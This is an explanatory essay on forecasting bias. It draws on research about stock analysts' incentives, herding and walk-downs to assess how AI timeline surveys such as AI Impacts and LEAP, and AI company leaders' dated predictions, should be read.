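Hong and Kubik studied which analysts got better jobs. Each year they classed ten firms as prestigious, using a magazine poll of money managers. They scored each analyst's accuracy over three years relative to others who covered the same companies, and measured optimism by how often the analyst's forecast was above the consensus. They controlled for experience, employer, year and the number of companies covered and, when comparing optimism, also for accuracy.

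| Analyst's record | Chance of moving down from a top-ten firm | Chance of moving up to a top-ten firm |
|---|---|---|
| All analysts with three years' experience | 7.8% a year | 2.7% a year |
| Least accurate tenth | 62% higher | 52% lower |
| Most accurate tenth | 32% lower (could be chance) | 41% higher |
| Most optimistic tenth | 38% lower | 90% higher |
| Least optimistic tenth | No clear effect | No clear effect |

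Accuracy mattered, but extreme optimism helped about twice as much as extreme accuracy in getting into a top firm. Inaccuracy hurt analysts less if they covered their employer's recent IPO clients. For analysts who covered none, being among the least accurate raised the yearly chance of moving down by about six percentage points. If such clients made up 5% of the companies they covered, the increase was about four points. The penalty for inaccuracy also shrank during the stock-market boom, from 8.1 points in 1986–95 to 4.6 in 1996–2000.

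These rewards could produce optimistic forecasts without any analyst shading. Hong and Kubik say that Merrill Lynch hired Henry Blodget after Jonathan Cohen left. Cohen relied on valuation models and could not accept technology companies' revenue projections, while Blodget, a former reporter, was happy to follow them. If Blodget believed the projections, Merrill Lynch got optimistic forecasts by hiring someone who was already optimistic. *Forecasting in a Polarized World* gives evidence of similar sorting. Analysts interpret chief executives' statements through their own political views, and tend to join brokerage firms whose analysts share those views.

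Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000), in *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, found that inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs over inaccurate forecasts. The same was true of bold forecasts, meaning ones far from the consensus, even when they were equally accurate. Inexperienced analysts also stayed closer to the consensus, as theories of career-driven herding predict. Dismissals are harder to identify in the data than moves between firms, because an analyst who disappears from the database may have left for a better job elsewhere.

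### The walk-down

Analysts' forecasts of a company's earnings often start the year too high, fall as the announcement approaches, and end slightly below what the company reports. Researchers call this the walk-down. It suits managers, who benefit from high expectations early in the year and can then announce that they beat the forecast.

Ke and Yu (2006) found that analysts whose forecasts went from too optimistic to too pessimistic were less likely to be fired. They also describe a 2004 study by Richardson, Teoh and Wysocki, which found that this shift was more severe at companies whose managers wanted to sell their own shares. This is better evidence of strategy than the shift alone, because it connects the bias to the people who gain from it. Ke and Yu ended their sample in June 2000 because a new regulation that October stopped managers from giving important information to selected people.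 The regulation removed part of the reward for pleasing managers, so it would be useful to compare forecasts from before and after it, but Ke and Yu left that to others.

A walk-down can also occur when forecasters have nobody to please. Patatoukas, Yezegel and Zeng (2018), in *Forecast Walk-Downs and Strategic Incentives for Bias*, found one in GDP forecasts by economists affiliated with the Federal Reserve System, who have strong reasons to be unbiased. Excluding corporate profits from GDP did not remove it. Patatoukas et al. attribute the walk-down to downturns being much harder to forecast than upturns.

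Suppose growth is 3% in eight years out of ten and −2% in the other two, and nobody can recognise a downturn until it has started. A forecaster who reports the most likely outcome will say 3% every January. By December the average forecast will have fallen to 2%, even though the forecaster was honest. A forecaster who reports the mean will say 2% every January and then revise up or down, so the average forecast will not fall. Downturns that are hard to predict therefore produce a walk-down only if forecasters report the most likely outcome, underestimate the risk of a downturn, or happen to experience more downturns than they had reason to expect.

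This explanation accounts for forecasts that start too high and fall towards the truth. It does not obviously explain why they end up below the truth, or why the walk-down is steeper when managers want to sell shares. Analysts might still be honest at the end, since companies have some freedom in how they calculate earnings and can use it to beat an accurate forecast. Strategy probably causes part of the walk-down in earnings forecasts, but a run of downward revisions is weak evidence of it.

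### Brokerage mergers

Lim found that forecasts were more optimistic for companies covered by fewer analysts. This could mean that competition keeps analysts honest, or only that small and obscure companies are harder to judge. In *Competition and Bias* (2010), Hong and Kacperczyk separated these explanations by studying mergers between brokerage firms. If both firms had an analyst covering the same company, the merged firm usually kept only one. Analysts at other firms who covered that company therefore lost a competitor for reasons unrelated to the company's prospects.

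The study covers 15 mergers between 1980 and 2005, which affected 948 companies. It measures bias as the forecast minus actual earnings per share, divided by the share price. Hong and Kacperczyk matched each affected company with others of similar size, valuation, past returns and number of analysts, and calculated

effect = (change in bias at affected companies) − (change in bias at similar companies),

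where each change runs from the year before the merger to the year after. The affected companies lost one analyst on average, and the average bias rose by 0.13% of the share price, from a typical level of almost 3%. On a $40 share, the rise is about five cents of annual earnings.

The effect was much larger for companies covered by fewer analysts. Where five or fewer analysts covered a company before the merger, bias rose by 0.78% of the share price, or 31 cents on a $40 share. It rose by 0.17% for companies with six to twenty analysts and by 0.03% for those with more than twenty, though the last increase could be due to chance.

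The 95% interval for the overall estimate just includes zero, but several checks support the estimate. Bias rose by almost as much, 0.11%, among analysts who worked for neither merging firm, so the increase did not come from merged firms keeping the more optimistic analyst. Bias did not change for companies that only one of the merging firms had covered, and the affected companies' actual earnings did not change either.

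Hong and Kacperczyk suggest that a larger group of analysts is more likely to include someone independent, who can force the others to admit bad news. In October 2007 Meredith Whitney, a little-known analyst at the brokerage firm Oppenheimer, warned that Citibank might go bankrupt because of its mortgage holdings. More than twenty analysts covered the bank, and others reported the same problems only after Whitney did.

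This is the strongest evidence that analysts' incentives affect what they publish, because a competitor's dismissal gives the remaining analysts no new information about a company's earnings. The remaining analysts could still be reporting honestly, though, because they also lose the competitor's research, and sincere optimists may stay optimistic for longer when they see less evidence against their view. This effect would also matter most at companies with few analysts.

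The study also made a simple comparison across companies, in which having one fewer analyst was associated with at most 0.02% more bias, about a sixth of the effect from the mergers. This comparison is misleading because analysts prefer to cover companies they like, so the companies with the most analysts also attract the most optimists, which hides much of the benefit of competition.

*Does Crowdsourced Research Discipline Sell-Side Analysts?* (Jame, Markov and Wolfe, 2017) examines how professional analysts were affected by competition from Estimize, an open website that collects short-term earnings forecasts from the public. After Estimize added a company, professionals' short-term forecasts for it became less biased than those for similar companies, especially if few professionals covered it. Their longer-term forecasts and recommendations were as biased as before.

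### Herding and exaggeration

Guedj and Bouchaud found that analysts' forecasts were 3 to 10 times closer to each other than to actual earnings, and concluded that analysts must be copying each other. But the same pattern can arise without copying. If all the analysts covering a company have nearly the same information and their forecasts differ by about 2 cents, an unforeseeable event that moves earnings by 20 cents will make their errors about ten times as large as their disagreements.

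Analysts influence each other's forecasts. Cohn and Juergens (2014) estimate that when one analyst publishes a forecast a cent above another's latest, the other raises theirs by 0.21 to 0.36 cents as a result. This may be honest learning. Cohn and Juergens found no support for the idea that career concerns push analysts towards or away from the consensus.

A better test is whether the direction of an analyst's error depends on which side of the consensus the forecast is on. Suppose the consensus is $2.00 and an analyst's evidence justifies $2.10. If the analyst herds and publishes $2.04, actual earnings will on average be above the forecast. If the analyst exaggerates and publishes $2.24, they will on average be below it. In 2006 Dan Bernhardt, Murillo Campello and Edward Kutsoati published a test of this kind and found that analysts exaggerate. One estimate is that analysts' forecasts are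 about 2.4 times as far from the consensus as their evidence justifies, as in the $2.24 example. That is near the bottom of the range for economists' interest rate forecasts.

As with the economists, honest overconfidence could produce the same numbers. Yin and Zhang's *Tournaments of Financial Analysts* offers some evidence of strategy. It treats analysts as competing for annual rankings and for rewards within their firms. Between 1991 and 2007, analysts who were behind partway through the year were more likely than those ahead to become bolder, and the difference was larger when less time remained. Analysts who are behind have a reason to take risks to catch up, but overconfidence alone should not make them bolder when they fall behind.

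The finding that inexperienced analysts stay close to the consensus is compatible with their exaggerating how much they differ from it. An honest forecaster with weaker evidence gives the consensus more weight, so inexperienced analysts may be closer to it than their colleagues and still be further from it than their evidence justifies.

The evidence of herding is stronger for recommendations than for earnings forecasts. Narasimhan Jegadeesh and Woojin Kim studied recommendations for 5,714 companies between 1993 and 2005, in work that Emory University's business school summarised in *Analysts might herd but don't trample investors* (2011). Share prices reacted more strongly when an analyst moved away from the consensus than when one moved towards it, which suggests that investors expect herding and allow for it. Lin found in *Analyst Distraction and Herding in Stock Recommendations* that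 analysts herd less when events at other companies temporarily distract them.

The difference may arise because a company's earnings announcement shows whether a forecast was right, while nothing shows so clearly whether a recommendation to buy was right. That would fit Marinovic and colleagues' prediction about reputation when nobody can check a forecast. If so, people who publish distant AGI dates would be more likely to herd than to exaggerate. However, no study was designed to test this explanation, and recommendations also differ from forecasts in having only a few categories.

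### Conditions for detecting shading

Researchers could detect shading among stock analysts partly because each analyst made many forecasts. Hong and Kubik averaged each analyst's results over three years, since one year's errors are mostly luck. AGI can arrive only once, and averaging across a thousand forecasters wouldn't help much, because the same unforeseen breakthrough or delay would affect all their errors.

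Researchers can also check analysts' forecasts quickly. They could measure a 60% bias at a one-year horizon after only a year, but someone who predicts AGI in 2045 may retire before anyone can check the prediction.

Outside changes to incentives are the only condition that AI timelines could meet before AGI arrives. Hong and Kacperczyk needed actual earnings to measure the bias, but a researcher could find out whether incentives affect timelines by comparing the dates people give before and after their incentives change. If employees who left an AI company and sold their shares then gave dates two years later than colleagues who stayed did, this would suggest that their stake had influenced their published dates. But they might have left because they had become more sceptical, and they would have lost access to unreleased systems. The merger study largely avoided both problems, because the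 analysts it tracked at other firms kept their jobs and their own sources. A comparable test for AI timelines would need an event that changes what forecasters gain from an early or late date without changing what they know.

Forecasts of next year's AI capabilities can be made repeatedly and checked quickly, so they could reveal a forecaster's habits. But they may be weak evidence about the same person's AGI date. Stock analysts' bias was six times as large a year before an earnings announcement as a month before, and competition from Estimize improved their short-term forecasts but left their longer-term ones unchanged.

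## What AI timeline surveys ask and what their medians mean

Surveys are the closest thing AI forecasting has to the long forecast records of economists and stock analysts. The same organisers ask hundreds or thousands of people nearly the same questions every year or so. Most respondents have no clients and no published forecast to defend, so they have less reason to shade their answers than a famous forecaster. But the dates newspapers quote from these surveys are calculated from the answers in several steps, and each step can move the date by years or decades.

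### Who answers the AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI venues four times. The surveys had 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in October 2023 and 1,580 in December 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) describes the 2023 survey, and *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* (AI Impacts, 2026) gives the December 2024 results.

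In 2023 AI Impacts invited about 20,000 people to take its survey, everyone it could find contact details for who had published at one of six venues in the previous year. About 15% took part, so the results could be skewed if people with unusual views were more likely to reply. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods describes several precautions. The invitation gave the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and the organisers sent many reminders and paid respondents $50. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% finished, so few people left because they disliked what they saw.

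Researchers who did their first degree in Asia were only 84% as likely to respond as the average, and they expected human-level AI about 11 years earlier than everyone else. Their lower response rate makes the published date slightly too late. If 40% of the people invited had studied in Asia, they would make up about 34% of respondents, and correcting the shortfall would make the average date less than a year earlier.

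Reminders and payments cannot correct for who becomes an AI researcher. Sarma and colleagues warn that surveys like this may overrepresent people optimistic about the field's potential. Grace and colleagues note that their respondents are experts in AI research but not in forecasting.

### From three answers to one curve

Each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities for a milestone. AI Impacts randomly assigned half of them to a "fixed-probabilities" wording, which asked how many years it would take to reach a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of the milestone. The other half got a "fixed-years" wording, which asked how likely the milestone was within a given number of years. The table shows the median answers for high-level machine intelligence, the milestone defined by tasks. The medians come from *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024), a reanalysis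 of the 2023 data.

| Wording | Question | Median answer |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed probabilities | Years until a 10% chance | 5 years |
| Fixed probabilities | Years until a 50% chance | 20 years |
| Fixed probabilities | Years until a 90% chance | 50 years |
| Fixed years | Chance within 10 years | 10% |
| Fixed years | Chance within 20 years | 30% |
| Fixed years | Chance within 40 years | 50% |

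Researchers asked when the chance would reach 50% typically said in 20 years. Those asked for the chance within 20 years typically said 30%, and they reached 50% only at 40 years. The wording was assigned at random, so the two halves should have held the same beliefs. After AI Impacts processed the answers, the median wait was 17 years under one wording and 34 under the other, which puts the date in 2040 or 2057.

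In their preprint, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) say they do not know which wording is more accurate, so they gave the two equal weight. The combined median was 2047, down from 2060 in the 2022 survey. That 13-year drop, which newspapers reported as a big change of opinion, is smaller than the 17-year gap between the wordings. The interview question "When will we have AGI?" resembles the fixed-probabilities wording, which produces earlier dates.

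AI Impacts next turns each person's three answers into a full distribution by fitting a gamma curve, which is right-skewed and has only two adjustable numbers, so it cannot in general match all three points. For one respondent who gave a 90% chance within 150 years, the fitted curve implies 99.98%. Adamczewski refitted the data with curves that pass through all three points and found that this barely changed the overall results, because most of the original fits were acceptable.

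How AI Impacts combines the curves matters much more. For each calendar year it averages everyone's probabilities, and the headline date is the year in which that average reaches 50%. Averaging the years themselves would not work, because a few people gave enormous numbers that pushed the mean answer to the question about a 50% chance to 1,310 years. AI Impacts could instead take the median probability for each year. Suppose five researchers put the chance of arrival by 2030 at 0%, 0%, 0%, 10% and 60%, and the chance by 2100 at 10%, 60%, 95%, 100% and 100%. The average is 14% for 2030 and 73% for 2100, while the median is 0% for 2030 and 95% for 2100.

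An average of respondents' forecasts gives higher chances of very early and very late arrival than a typical respondent does, because it includes disagreement between people as well as each person's own doubt. The published 2023 curve reaches 10% in 2027, while the median respondent reached 10% in 2028 under one wording and 2033 under the other. The date for a 10% chance therefore depends on how the answers are combined.

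Respondents disagree widely. When Adamczewski pooled the questions about tasks and occupations, the middle half of respondents gave chances of full automation by 2048 ranging from 1% to 60%. The narrow band around the published curve shows only how precisely AI Impacts has measured the average, but a casual reader could easily mistake it for the range of expert opinion.

### Tasks and occupations

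The 69-year gap between the survey's dates for tasks (2047) and for occupations (2116) is hard to justify. If machines can do every task more cheaply than people, they can also do every job more cheaply, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. No individual gave both dates, because AI Impacts randomly assigned 1,714 people to the question about tasks and 774 to the one about occupations. The gap also exceeded 60 years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

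Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap. One difference is that only the people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption". In Adamczewski's recalculation, which puts the median for occupations at 2110 instead of 2116, the chance of automation by 2110 is 80% for all tasks and 50% for all occupations. If the instruction to assume no disruption explained the whole gap, respondents would have to give a 37.5% chance to a disruption that still held AI back in 2110, since 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. For 2051 the figures are about 52% and 20%, which would require a chance of about 60%. Few researchers can have thought a disaster was more likely than not to stop AI progress by the middle of the century, so the instruction explains little of the gap.

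The order of the questions is a more likely cause. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents predicted when machines would replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. Anyone who has just thought about the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date for all occupations. Respondents may also have pictured companies adopting the machines, although the question told them to consider only feasibility.

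Adamczewski gave the two questions equal weight and took medians instead of means, which produced a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. Adamczewski was only moderately confident about combining the questions and had very little confidence that medians were better than means. The recommended summary is therefore the range 2048 to 2103.

When articles quote a date from the survey, they usually quote the earlier one, for tasks. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cited the survey and found seven that gave a date for human-level AI. Six gave only the date for tasks, one gave both, and none gave only the date for occupations. The public can therefore hear mostly the earlier date even if respondents did not shade their answers.

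### The LEAP median

The Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists, technologists and members of the public. The panel also includes superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting competitions.

Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the survey round that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. For its AGI question, panelists gave the probability that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and then the year in which they expected this if it happened. The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that does at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation better than a human at the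 90th percentile, and that costs no more than five times as much to run as the human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% probability. For the date, given that it happened, the median was 2050 and the quartiles were 2039 and 2065. "Experts expect AGI by 2050" would be a natural headline, but 2050 is the median only of the cases in which the panel agrees before 2100. Multiplying by 80% gives the overall chances:

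- by 2039, 0.8 × 25% = 20%
- by 2050, 0.8 × 50% = 40%
- by 2065, 0.8 × 75% = 60%

The overall median is the year t in which

0.8 × P(agreement by t, if it happens before 2100) = 0.5,

so the probability inside the brackets has to be 62.5%. That is halfway between the 50% at 2050 and the 75% at 2065, which gives roughly 2057. A lognormal curve fitted to the same three dates gives 2056.

The result is only approximate, because the median probability and the median date may come from different people. Suppose three experts give probabilities of 60%, 80% and 100%, and conditional medians of 2040, 2050 and 2060, with each expert's dates spread evenly from 2030 onwards. Combining the two group medians, 80% and 2050, gives 2055. If 60% goes with 2040, 80% with 2060 and 100% with 2050, the experts' overall medians are about 2047, 2068 and 2050, so the true group median is 2050. If 60% goes with 2050,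 80% with 2040 and 100% with 2060, it is 2060. Calculating the true group median therefore requires the individual answers, which show who gave which probability and date.

The LEAP median of about 2057 is ten years later than the 2047 in the AI Impacts survey, even though the LEAP milestone excludes physical work and the panel answered after two and a half more years of fast progress. This is partly because LEAP reports medians while AI Impacts averages probabilities, and partly because the 2047 date is conditional on no major disruption. The LEAP panelists were also forecasting when they would agree that AGI had arrived, which could be some time after it does.

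### Forecasting what the panel will say

LEAP caused a dispute soon after it began by asking panelists to forecast the panel's later opinion. In an early round, panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress and forecast what percentage of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that each description best matched reality. The average expert said 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow progress. The institute reported these figures as the probabilities of the scenarios.

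A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum objected in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) that a share of votes is not a probability. Someone who is 51% sure that 30% of the panel will choose "slow" and someone who is 99% sure will both answer 30%. Similarly, a forecast that a candidate will get 55% of the vote does not imply a 55% chance of winning.

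A panelist's expected share of votes for "rapid" is

the sum, over possible futures, of (probability of that future) × (share of the panel that would choose "rapid" in it).

The expected share of panelists who will choose "rapid" equals the probability of rapid progress only if the panel will be unanimous whatever happens. One panelist might think there is a 23% chance that progress will be so fast that everyone chooses "rapid", and a 77% chance that nobody does. Another might be certain that progress will be ambiguous and that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid". Both have an expected share of 23%, but the second sees no chance that most of the panel will choose "rapid". If the question had asked for the median share, the first panelist would have answered 0%.

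The critic also thought that the slow scenario was too ambitious to represent the least possible progress. In that scenario, by 2030 AI can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. Panelists had no slower option and might have taken this one as a starting point. A LEAP report author replied that "best matching" covers any slower outcome, and that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already happened. The author defended the question about future votes because the institute can check the answers and reward accurate ones. In December 2025 the institute changed its report to say that the average expert expected 23% of panelists to choose "rapid", and made the same change to *Introducing LEAP*, its launch post.

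The 2026 question about AGI avoids this problem because panelists gave the probability of a definite event, a majority agreeing that AGI has arrived. But AGI's arrival and that agreement could be years apart. A panelist who expects colleagues to disagree about whether AGI has arrived, as Brockman and Hassabis do, should name a later year than the one in which they expect AGI itself. The later year is an honest answer to the question, but a reader who takes it as the date of AGI will plan for too late a date.

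### Anonymity, scores and distant rewards

Every forecaster on Metaculus builds a public track record, unlike respondents to either survey. The Metaculus median for AGI is about 2033, some 24 years earlier than LEAP's, partly because Metaculus's definition is easier to meet. The table compares forecasters' incentives in the two surveys and on Metaculus.

| | AI Impacts | LEAP | Metaculus |
|---|---|---|---|
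| Who replies | About 15% of the researchers invited | Chosen experts and superforecasters, plus members of the public | Anyone who signs up |
| Names | Published without names | Reported by group | Usernames with public records |
| Scoring | None | Accuracy, including accuracy about the panel's later views | Points for accuracy under a proper scoring rule |
| Reward | $50 for taking part | Payments that can depend on accuracy | Mostly points, with prizes in some tournaments |

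AI Impacts respondents have no reason to misreport, but also no reason to spend more than the 15 minutes the survey takes. Anonymity probably protects honesty better there than in the Philadelphia Fed's survey, because most AI researchers have no published forecast to copy into the form. Metaculus users have a track record to protect and can see the current median, so they have the motive and the means to herd, although the scoring rule rewards them for reporting what they believe. People who choose to forecast AI may also expect more from it than others do.

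Scoring works less well for distant dates. A prize of $100 payable in 2050 is worth about $31 today at an interest rate of 5%, which is a weak reason to think hard. The delay alone does not make anyone misreport, because it shrinks the reward equally whatever happens. A distortion appears if money is worth more or less to the forecaster once AGI exists. Suppose the organiser uses Brier's quadratic score, the forecaster believes that the probability of AGI by 2040 is p, and a dollar in a world with AGI is worth v times as much to them as a dollar in a world without it. The best probability to publish is then

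y = pv / (pv + 1 − p).

If a dollar matters equally with or without AGI (v = 1), forecasters do best by publishing p, the probability they actually believe. Someone who believes 50% but expects AGI to make everybody so rich that another dollar matters only a quarter as much does best by publishing 20%. Someone who expects to lose their job to AGI, so that a dollar matters twice as much, should publish 67%. If forecasters expect money to be worthless after AGI, or expect nobody to be left to pay them, their best answer is 0% whatever they believe.

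Prizes in existing surveys are probably too small for many people to do this calculation. But the problem would keep larger prizes from making distant forecasts more honest, and it could also make the market price of a bet on AGI too low.

The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to get around the problem by paying for something it can observe sooner. In its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts forecast threats to humanity, including AI. For distant questions, the institute rewarded participants for predicting what other participants would say. The LEAP question about the end of 2030 is similar, except that the panel will have seen several more years of evidence when it votes.

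If the reward depends on a group's present opinion, a forecaster with unusual private evidence has to leave it out, because the others do not have it, and so the organiser is rewarding herding. It is better to reward forecasters for predicting the result of a vote in 2030, because much of today's private evidence will be public by then.

### The forecasts against the outcomes

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute checked the 2022 tournament's short-term predictions about AI. The table shows the probabilities the two groups had given to the outcomes that occurred.

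| What happened by mid-2025 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| The best score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The best score on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| The best score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| AI reaching the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

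All four results were better than the forecasters had expected. Good forecasters should sometimes be surprised, and these four surprises shared a cause, the speed of AI progress. Even so, the chance of all four happening cannot be higher than the chance of the least likely one, which was 2.3% in the superforecasters' forecasts and 8.6% in the experts'.

Todd, a LEAP panelist, also broke down the October 2026 scorecard by group. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated AI the most. AI experts had done better but had still expected progress to be slower than it was, and only AI company leaders had expected it to be somewhat faster.

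| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of programming problems | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026, well above the average of every group | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
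| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics | AI researchers in December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |

The last row comes from the AI Impacts survey, which gave the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions that each carry a million-dollar prize, as an example. Respondents in the previous round had put the same milestone in about 2050, so researchers had become slightly more pessimistic less than two years before AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe how fluids flow. LEAP's experts in 2025 were more hopeful but disagreed widely. Sarma and colleagues report that a quarter of them put the chance of a Millennium Prize solution by 2040 at 81% or more, and another quarter put it at 30% or less. Todd had put the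 chance of one by the end of 2027 at 7%.

AI progress nearly reached another of the LEAP panel's forecasts while the survey was still open. METR measures the length of software tasks that AI can complete at a given success rate, based on how long the tasks take skilled humans. On 20 April 2026 the record at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which reached 3.1 hours. Todd dates the result to April, so some panelists' year-end forecasts may have been for a level that an existing model had already reached.

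These comparisons probably exaggerate how much forecasters underestimated AI progress. In October 2026, a forecast for December can already be shown to be too low if AI has passed it, but it can't be shown to be too high until the year ends. Todd's own median forecast for the revenue of the leading AI companies, $225 billion by the end of 2026, may turn out to be too high. The forecast for the share of work tasks avoids this problem because its deadline had passed, and it missed by a modest amount. The FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro results are so far above the forecasts that the timing of the comparison hardly matters.

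Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

### Why most forecasts were too late

Anonymous surveys count against the idea that people forecast late dates because they fear looking foolish over an early one. AI researchers answering the AI Impacts survey had no audience, yet they forecast a famous mathematical result about 28 years too late. Superforecasters had the strongest reason to be accurate, since they earned that title through accuracy, but their forecasts were further off than the experts'. The possibility that rewards lose their value after AGI does not explain the late forecasts either, because it cannot affect a forecast of next year's test scores.

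The AI Impacts data show little sign of herding. People can herd only if they know where the consensus is, and these researchers apparently did not. Only 10% said they disagreed "a lot" with the typical AI researcher about the date of human-level AI, although the probabilities they gave for the same year ranged from almost zero to near certainty.

Herding is harder to rule out in LEAP, where the institute publishes the results of each round. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, the institute asked panelists how large AI's impact would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale where 8 is comparable to electricity and 9 to agriculture. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, so the gap between the groups roughly halved. Superforecasters may have moved towards the experts, or both groups may have responded to the same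 news, with superforecasters moving more because they started lower. Showing last round's median to a random half of the panel would separate these explanations. The institute already runs framing tests within LEAP, so it could add this one.

The evidence for poor extrapolation is more direct. The METR time horizon would have to double about every seven months to grow from 1.5 hours in April to the 3.4 hours that the experts predicted for December. In 2025, METR had found the same average pace for the years since 2019, but it had also found a pace of about four months in the most recent data. Doubling every four months would give 6.4 hours by December, close to the 6 hours that Todd predicted.

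The panel's answers for later years are harder to defend. The median expert did not expect an 80% time horizon of eight hours until 2030. Going from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to eight hours in 2030 means doubling about once every two and a half to three years. Even at the older pace of doubling every seven months, AI would pass eight hours in autumn 2027. The experts may have expected an abrupt slowdown, perhaps because money or computing power would run short. They may also have thought in added hours rather than doublings, which would make eight hours seem far from three.

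Todd admits to a version of the second mistake. On a steady exponential trend, a test score that rises from 2% to 4% will later rise from 10% to 20% in the same amount of time, not from 10% to 12%, and Todd says his early forecasts did not fully account for this. In early 2025 it was also unclear whether the faster progress seen since 2024 would last, and his forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. He had corrected both habits by the end of 2025, and his forecasts then became more accurate. A forecaster who had been shading to protect a reputation would have had no reason to improve after learning how growth curves work.

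Splitting the difference between two trends was a reasonable response to uncertainty, so part of the error was bad luck. Everyone faced the same uncertainty, so they all missed in the same direction when the faster trend held. Dozens of late forecasts from 2025 may therefore be evidence of little more than one surprise. But luck is a less complete explanation given that participants in the 2022 tournament had already missed in the same direction over an earlier period. By spring 2026 the LEAP experts could have read those results, yet their median for December still implied the slower trend.

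Forecasters do not always predict dates that are too late. Of the 18 tasks that AI Impacts included in both 2016 and 2023, researchers moved their predictions later for 15, which suggests that they had come to see the 2016 dates as too early. Past errors therefore give a reason to move the LEAP median of about 2057 earlier, but no good way to choose how much earlier. The panel predicted much slower progress on test scores than occurred but was about right on employment, and its definition of AGI depends on more than test scores, since it also limits cost and requires a majority to agree.

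## AI timelines published by company leaders, scenario writers and sceptics

AI researchers who answer anonymous surveys have little to gain from naming one year rather than another. The people whose dates reach the newspapers have more at stake, because some sell AI, some campaign about it, and some have spent years telling the public not to believe the hype. Each group can gain from either an early or a late date.

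| Group | Possible gains from an early date | Possible gains from a late date |
|---|---|---|
| Company leaders | Investment, recruits, attention from governments | Less pressure for regulation, no embarrassment when a year passes |
| Scenario writers | Readers, urgency for the policies they want | Trust from people who dislike dramatic forecasts |
| Sceptics and academics | Grants and interest in their field | Protection from ridicule, consistency with what they have already said |

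### Company leaders

Four of the best-known AI executives have all made dated forecasts. The third column gives the position in December 2026.

| Who and when | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, July 2020 | AI vastly smarter than humans in less than five years | Too early |
| Musk, March 2024 | AI probably smarter than any single human in 2025 | Too early |
| Sam Altman of OpenAI, September 2024 | Superintelligence possibly in "a few thousand days" | Open |
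| Altman, January 2025 | The first AI agents may join the workforce in 2025 | Too early |
| Dario Amodei, January 2025 | AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things, most likely in 2026–2027 | Open |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI writing 90% of code in three to six months | Too early |
| Demis Hassabis, March 2025 | AGI in five to ten years | Open |
| Musk, January 2026 | AI smarter than any human by the end of 2026, or 2027 at the latest | Open |

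All four forecasts that have come due were too early. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026), whose graders are anonymous, gives the same verdict on the three it tracks (Musk's from 2024, Altman's on agents and Amodei's on code). Some of these verdicts are open to argument. Altman wrote only that agents "may" join the workforce, which is hard to prove wrong. Amodei was wrong about the software industry, but by October 2026 Anthropic was telling investors that its models wrote "a large and growing share" of its own code. Altman's "few thousand days" would be almost impossible to grade, because two thousand days from September 2024 ends in early 2030 and five thousand ends in mid-2038.

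AI company leaders' errors look smaller when compared with those of other groups. In Todd's scorecard, the leaders were the only group that expected somewhat too much, while the others expected too little.

Since 2020, Musk's predicted date has stayed one to five years away. An honest forecaster who always published a 25% quantile would show much the same pattern, but Musk said "probably" in 2024, which implies a chance of more than half. Hassabis's forecast has moved earlier, from a range beginning in 2030 in March 2025 to an estimate of two to three years, or 2028 to 2029, by November 2026.

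Critics most often suggest that company leaders name early dates to raise money. Hassabis, whose company belongs to Google, has named later dates than Amodei and Musk, whose companies raise money from outside investors. The funding motive could explain this difference, but so could Hassabis's stricter definition of AGI. An early date also helps companies recruit, because an engineer who believes it has more reason to join now and accept shares as pay.

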